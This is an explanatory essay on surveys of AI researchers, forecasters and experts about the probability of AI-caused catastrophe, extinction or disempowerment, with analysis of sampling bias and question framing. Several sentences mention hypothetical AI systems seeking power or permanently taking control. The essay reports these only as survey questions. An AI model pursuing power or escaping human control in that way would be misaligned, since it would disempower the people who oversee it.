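Researchers who fear a sudden catastrophe could lose focus on it. Prunkl and Whittlestone report that some of them think their problem dwarfs every near-term concern. In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Hinton said his worries "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Sudden and gradual harms may also need different safeguards. Kasirzadeh recommends international monitoring of advanced AI development to guard against a decisive event, and a network of regulators who watch for slow damage in their own sectors and share data. Those regulators might notice wages falling over ten years, but they would be little use in a six-month intelligence explosion.

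Researchers who study present harms have a different reason for caution. Whittaker objects to treating harm to vulnerable people as unimportant until it threatens everyone, and treating present harms as warning signs could repeat that mistake. A family that a screening tool treats unfairly deserves help even if its case never contributes to a collapse. Gebru and colleagues want to hold particular companies responsible, which becomes harder if people attribute the harm to many interacting systems. A well-documented harm may also look speculative once someone presents it as the first step towards the end of civilisation.

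*Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, suggests cooperating without merging through an "incompletely theorised agreement", an idea from law in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Gebru and Bengio make some of the same demands of developers, and these could be a starting point.

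## Surveys that ask researchers for probabilities

Hubinger and Christiano chose to publish their estimates, so their figures cannot show how common such worry is among the thousands of people who publish AI research. AI Impacts, a California research project led by Katja Grace, asked these researchers for their own estimates in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using nearly identical wording each time.

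### Whom AI Impacts asked

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. It received 352 answers in 2016, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, and 738 in 2022. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report collecting about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers and finding email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

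To test whether payment would raise the response rate, AI Impacts first offered 5% of the researchers on its list $50 each, or a charitable donation of the same value, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of participants.

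Some questions asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would be feasible. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061 in the 2016 survey, in 2060 in the 2022 survey, and in 2047 in the 2023 survey, which took place little more than a year after the previous one.

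### A median of 5%

The 2023 survey asked nearly all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

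Each person also answered one of three questions about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% both for the version with no time limit and for the version limited to the next 100 years. The third version covered only cases where the cause was people's inability to control AI, yet its median was higher, at 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

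According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers had estimated something broader, because the questions also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between the two outcomes. Some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

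The median had also been 5% in 2016 and 2022. But the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers also expected HLMI thirteen years sooner than they had in 2022, so expecting it sooner did not make them more afraid of it. The wider range of conferences probably doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences had similar opinions to the rest.

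### Optimists who take extinction seriously

Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which makes them about a third of all respondents. Overall, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the optimists in this group outnumbered the pessimists. Of all the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

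A researcher who thinks AI will probably be wonderful may give catastrophe the same probability as one who thinks AI will probably be bad, so we can learn little about how many researchers dismiss the danger by counting optimists.

Respondents still disagreed substantially. On the extinction question with no time limit, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a minority of high answers raised the mean to 16%, more than three times the median.

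The survey also covered parts of the argument for a new kind of danger, including the feedback loop that worries Christiano, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the feedback-loop argument about an even chance of being broadly right. When asked directly about the first two years after HLMI, however, the median respondent gave explosive progress only a 20% chance and AI "vastly better than humans" a 10% chance. These answers had barely changed since 2016.

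Another question listed eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Bengio's argument about subgoals depends most on this trait, so many researchers appear to doubt that step in particular. However, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn a system's true reasons for a choice.

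### The 2024 survey and a newer one

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and 1,580 responded. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", without giving percentages. It also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, because the organization's 2023 survey was larger. The 2024 answers are the newest in the series, but they predate the events that have most changed the debate, including the attack on Hugging Face and the mathematical results of 2026.

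In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed. In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, and may have reached different kinds of respondents, so the gap is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

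### Did worried people answer more often?

AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 15%, and critics suspect that the researchers who didn't respond are less worried about AI. Scientific American reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results argued that unconcerned researchers might never have opened the survey.

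AI Impacts first replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. A later survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way had a 4% response rate. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so AI Impacts' other replies matter more.

Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end of the survey. This contradicts one version of the charge, that calm people gave up when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also works out a worst case, in which the people who left were exactly the least worried 5%, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

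It is harder to know about people who never started the survey. The invitation did not mention risk, but a researcher might have recognised Grace's name or remembered an earlier survey. AI Impacts therefore looked separately at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, yet their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest, so committed safety researchers cannot have produced the result by themselves.

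This is the best evidence against the charge, but it does not refute it. People who had hardly considered the question still chose to reply, and someone with no settled view may answer 5% merely as a polite way of saying "unlikely".

The median is also more sensitive to nonresponse than AI Impacts' reply suggests. In the question about HLMI, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If 48% of the researchers who did not respond would have done the same, the median for the whole group would be slightly below 5%. A ten-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents would not be surprising.

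People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher estimates. This bias would have lowered the overall estimates, contrary to the critics' suspicion. Women were also less likely to reply, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Their lower response rate probably raised the estimates of disaster, as the critics suspect, but only slightly, because women were about one in ten of the whole group. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had declined the survey to give their reasons, and only twelve did. Two of them mentioned the effects of such surveys, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

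More than a thousand researchers with papers at leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who did not respond thought the danger was zero, this would still show that some people who understand the technology are worried, which AI Impacts gives as a main reason for asking. The survey is much weaker evidence that the typical AI researcher believes the chance is 5%, because most of the researchers contacted did not respond and their views may differ.

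### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, surveyed researchers in natural language processing in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The respondents knew language models better than most AI researchers did. About 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

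The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, though people sometimes quote it as a probability. Researchers who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and at 60% could both have agreed that it was plausible. The statement also specified a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, so someone who feared one half as bad would have had to disagree. The result shows that the worry was common among specialists before chatbots made it a public issue, but it doesn't show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

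### Experts and superforecasters in one tournament

AI researchers know about AI but have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 89 experts in fields related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters. They made, discussed and revised forecasts in four stages.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 12% among domain experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

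The two groups also disagreed about catastrophe in general, but less. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The experts' figure is about twice the superforecasters', compared with more than five times for AI, so the superforecasters' lower estimates for AI don't just reflect greater optimism about all risks. For human extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%.

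Individual answers varied far more than the medians suggest. Excluding seven people who put the chance of extinction by AI at exactly zero, the lowest 5% of answers were below about one in a million and the highest 5% were above 37%.

The superforecasters earned their good record on questions that resolved soon, so it does not show that their figure here is correct. Dropout weakens the experts' figure. About half of them left during the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the final medians come from experts who were unusually willing to spend months on the subject.

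### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy work. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, co-wrote the paper, so the project includes people outside the group most worried about AI.

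Most of the questions are about outcomes that people can later check. The median expert expected, for example, that AI would assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of catastrophe from May and June 2026. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but this time the institute asked for two estimates. The first was for slow progress up to 2030, with AI still only a capable assistant. The second was for rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

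With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time to prevent one that killed a tenth of humanity.

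The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, defined as an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. On this question the superforecasters were more worried than the experts, at 70%, and the public was less worried, at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

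The panel also considered slower kinds of harm, closer to those Kasirzadeh fears. If progress was rapid, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if progress was rapid, or to $46 billion if it was slow.

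In the previous round, 57.5% of the experts nonetheless expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the same round, the experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity among the technologies of history, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They gave a 35% chance that it would rank higher, with agriculture or even the rise of humans, and a 30% chance that it would rank lower.

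Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened at all. The 80% is therefore a forecast of the panel's opinion, which could differ from whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute itself misdescribed a question of this type in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, and revised the post after readers pointed out the error.

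### Safety leaders, and the groups side by side

The highest group estimate comes from people who lead efforts to prevent existential catastrophe. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the people due to attend estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question did not specify a cause, so these figures may include some risk from nuclear war or engineered diseases. Because the group was self-selected, its median is not a reliable measure of opinion among AI researchers.

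| Group | Date | Event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extremely bad effects of HLMI, such as extinction, supposing it exists | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, through people's inability to control AI | None | 10% |
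| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament, domain experts | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | The same | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | 2% |
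| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | 25% |

The researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 2.13% are probabilities of different events, and neither event includes the other. If AI systems took power permanently and killed nobody, that would count only under the researchers' question. Only the tournament's question would cover a case where a terrorist used AI to design a germ that killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt.

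Comparisons within the table are more reliable when the event is the same. The panel's experts gave 10% even assuming rapid progress, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's experts gave without that assumption. The two groups contained different people, so this difference does not show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026. Researchers gave a median of 5% and safety leaders a median of 25% for nearly the same outcome. The difference in wording does not easily explain such a large gap, and the more obvious explanation is who was in each group.

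### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check an estimate of extinction by 2100, but some predictions the same researchers made about AI's abilities can now be checked. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came after three years.

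Progress was also faster than the 2026 panel expected. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

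An early success does not refute a forecast that gave it an even chance of happening within 27 years, and two cases are too few to judge how well a whole profession forecasts. Grace and colleagues had already warned that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters. The researchers' answers differ so widely that most of them must be wrong, although the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate.

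People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. In 2023, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence thirteen years earlier, while their average estimate of disaster fell. The panel's experts, however, put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Anyone who accepts those figures and thinks the results of 2026 make rapid progress more likely should move their estimate towards 10%. The increase need not be large, because the panel's rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical work, and a proof in number theory is little evidence of that.

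## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

AI Impacts asked its respondents for a probability of extinction whether or not they had worried about it. Other survey teams have let AI researchers name their own worries or pick them from a list, and extinction comes up far less often in their results. These results are compatible because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about propaganda.

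### An open question to 99,516 authors

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the few powerful voices in the public debate represent AI researchers. They expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's.

The survey team collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The papers came from the sections on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language, and had 165,226 different authors. The team invited 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and sent each two reminders but offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

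This sample is broader than AI Impacts' sample, which was drawn only from people with papers at leading conferences or in one journal. It includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI. They came from 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 8% in China. The questions were only in English.

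O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, the share of invited authors who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses responses from 4.3%. This leaves even more room for non-response bias than the 15% response rate in the AI Impacts survey, and the team assumes that some bias exists.

The survey's central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it did not help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and refined into 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team gives no measure of how often two people coding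 separately would have agreed.

The table shows 15 of the 51 categories. All the shares add up to about 137%, because many answers went into more than one category.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
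| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

### What the 3.4% can show

O'Donovan and colleagues classed the answers of about 126 people as existential risk. They call this finding a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

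The figure for existential risk depends heavily on how the coders defined their categories. Alignment and control, superintelligent AI, and disempowerment are all closely related to existential risk, and the four categories together cover at most 10.4% of the answers (less if some answers fell into two of them). Malicious use, the largest single category, covers about the same share. Karanam accepts that the small figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

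The team merged its categories of worry about how people use AI and found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. If the categories about AI beyond human control are merged in a similar way too, worries about what people do with AI still outnumber worries about AI beyond human control by more than two to one. The team's conclusion still holds, but the contrast is much weaker than 25% against 3%.

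The "malicious use" category may also include some fears of catastrophe, since it would cover both a researcher who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed germ and one who feared email scams. Karanam says that few respondents described a specific case, so nobody can tell how many had a mass killing in mind. The boundary with "misuse" is also blurred. The team defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its sample answer is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. Some respondents were clearer, including one who wrote that rogue superintelligence was no worry at all compared with the way people deploy far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

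Only about 33 people named fraud, a harm that nobody in this debate disputes. They were answering a question about priorities, and a researcher who is certain that criminals use chatbots may still think job losses matter more. The same applies to extinction. The 3.4% is the share who put it first, and it cannot tell us how many consider it plausible. (The UCL and AI Impacts teams disagree about which kind of question is more useful.)

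The answers also don't establish that researchers see AI as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change society slowly, and a researcher can worry about misinformation without sharing that prediction. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, though the question neither defined AGI nor gave a date.

Priorities differed by gender and employer. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to name hype and jobs, and almost none of them named the environment, compared with 2% in universities. According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in industry and universities put existential risk first.

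The UCL survey predates agents that can work alone for hours, and only 1.6% of respondents named the speed of development as their main worry. Two years later Dawn Song, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, linked the accelerating pace to agents that can now find and exploit flaws in real software. The UCL coders might have put that fear under speed, security or malicious use. But people sign a statement because they agree with it, so the number of signatures doesn't measure what share of the field agrees. No one has repeated UCL's open question since 2024, so we don't know how the answers would have changed.

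### Shared fears and unequal hopes

The UCL team also showed researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, and let them tick as many as they liked. Researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers' fourth most common choice was less contact between people, while the public's was worse customer service.

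The researchers came from all over the world and the public only from Britain, but the team checked the British researchers separately and found no substantial differences on the major issues. The list of harms is a bigger complication, because cybercrime ranked in the top three when people could tick it, but in the open question security came to 1.2% and fraud to 0.9%. To tick a box, people need only believe that AI could cause a harm, and most informed people believe that about cybercrime.

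Researchers and the public differed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. More than a third of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

A 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues helps explain how people can be both hopeful and worried. As O'Donovan and colleagues report, the survey team grouped people statistically by the pattern of their answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public, while sceptics made up 9.5% of the scientists and 25.3% of the public. Scientists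 who see AI as powerful seem to expect it to bring both harm and benefit, which fits AI Impacts' finding that many optimists also took extinction seriously.

The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. In their own survey, two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects, which is close to what Gebru and Bender demand. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any public text or images. Support for requiring explicit permission from the creators of such material was nearly as high among researchers in industry (43%) as among academics (47%).

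Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the UCL respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. In a smaller survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 475 members of a professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave their views, and 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

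The American public now looks more worried about speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. The poll does not show that the public is more cautious than researchers, because it came two years after the UCL survey and someone can oppose the greatest possible speed while thinking the current speed is fine.

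### A panel that could change its mind

A survey normally collects each person's first answer, but a Delphi study questions the same people several times. They answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see the rest of the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. People who misunderstood a definition can correct themselves, and a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without doing so in public. Disagreement that remains after several rounds is therefore more likely to be real.

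Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran such a study in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore consists of specialists in AI risk, unlike UCL's broad sample of authors.

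The experts considered 24 types of risk from *The AI risk repository*, which had condensed them from 1,725 entries in 74 earlier lists. For each type, they estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once for "business as usual", with no further measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

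When experts divide 100 points among five levels of severity, with catastrophe as the highest, their answers give both an average severity and a probability of catastrophe. Experts with the same average can differ on that probability. For example, an expert who puts 20 points on each level and one who puts all 100 on the middle level both have an average severity of 3, but the first allows a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and the second allows none.

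| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapon design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts rated false information almost as severe on average as the risks above it but gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe, so they must have put more points on the middle levels. The differences in average severity are too small for the order to mean much.

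### What counts as a catastrophe

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues set a far lower threshold for catastrophe than the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, so the panel's far more alarming figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's forecasts. The tournament required the death of a tenth of humanity, while Saeri and colleagues required more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used $100 billion as its threshold for a disaster rather than a catastrophe. If temporary falls in share prices count as losses, the flash crash of 2010 would have met Saeri and colleagues' threshold for catastrophe.

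The team first planned to set the threshold for "catastrophic" financial losses at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither category.

Combining the 18 risks into one figure would also be wrong. If each had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because they did not ask for a joint probability and the risks are probably linked. A single large cyberattack, for instance, could count under several headings.

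Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Their estimate for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%. The team deliberately kept its description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined a strict licensing law and another a few voluntary standards. The experts did not say which measures would work.

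Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many rules for managing risk, such as those for dams. The comparison is fair if the 10% is right, but there are reasons to doubt that figure. People who join a study of AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part, and others nominated themselves. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The team says its figures agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows up to a tenfold difference.

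The probabilities are also averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, which have no historical record, than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

### Why the worst risks are not always the top concerns

Every expert in the study also picked the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, on 26.8% of the lists, followed by the centralisation of power on 23.5%. Deliberate disinformation was on 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each on 21.6%. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of the lists, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The experts' choices were nearly as spread out as those of the UCL respondents.

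Two of the five most severe risks, competition and false information, are not among these top five concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use had the largest gap in the other direction, ranking eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

This is partly because only experts who knew a risk rated its severity, whereas everyone could name it as a concern. Someone who works on bioweapons has no special knowledge of overreliance but has probably watched colleagues trust a chatbot too much. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such risks are more salient to non-specialists, and that the experts cared about things the severity scale does not capture well. The scale suits sudden harms, since an attack that kills a million people is easier to picture than a slow decline in judgement that becomes "catastrophic".

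The severity ranking is better evidence of what specialists think a risk could do, and the list of concerns is better evidence of what the whole panel wants people to work on. Neither list gives much support to the idea that experts worry about either present harms or future catastrophe but not both. Disinformation and dangerous capabilities were within half a percentage point of each other.

### Who is exposed and who should act

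The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. It judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, told MIT's Sloan School of Management that competition gives laboratories and governments little reason to slow down or spend enough on safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary.

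The experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) called this a "severe threat" to those sectors. That wording is a little loose, because the experts rated how badly a sector would suffer if a harm occurred, and a vulnerable sector may never be hit. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the team says the bank had no influence on the data or the results.

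The experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached the study's standard for consensus 81% of the time when the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Better evidence could settle many of the disagreements about who is exposed, but it would do less to settle those about responsibility, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' agents do together.

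## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may give a very different figure when a survey words the question another way. If both questions ask about the same thing, the change in the answer is a framing effect. Some differences between surveys arise instead because the questions ask about different things, so the answers ought to differ. It can be hard to distinguish the two cases, because a small change in wording may also change the meaning.

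### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest framing effect in this field comes from a side experiment to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers surveyed 912 college graduates and first asked them for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the figures given by the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

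The organisers then questioned the same group again, this time giving them about ten examples of events with known probabilities. A tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. People now had to answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
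|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell almost a millionfold when people were asked for odds instead of a percentage. With eight billion people now alive, the AI percentage would imply 160 million expected deaths, and the AI odds would imply about 270.

Ezra Karger, research director of the institute that ran the tournament, discussed the result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger thinks most people have little feel for rare events and often cannot tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist that she was an optimist about AI and, in Karger's paraphrase, put the chance of extinction at "maybe like 15%".

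The examples may also have lowered people's answers. When the team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have badly misjudged the odds, or only meant that the risk was as small as the survey allowed them to say. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show how much each mattered.

Examples can improve an estimate too. Karger asked Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. We can check that answer against death records, but we have nothing comparable for extinction, so we can't tell whether the graduates' second answers were better than their first. Still, 1 in 15 million looks too low for a period of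 almost eighty years in which several countries have nuclear weapons.

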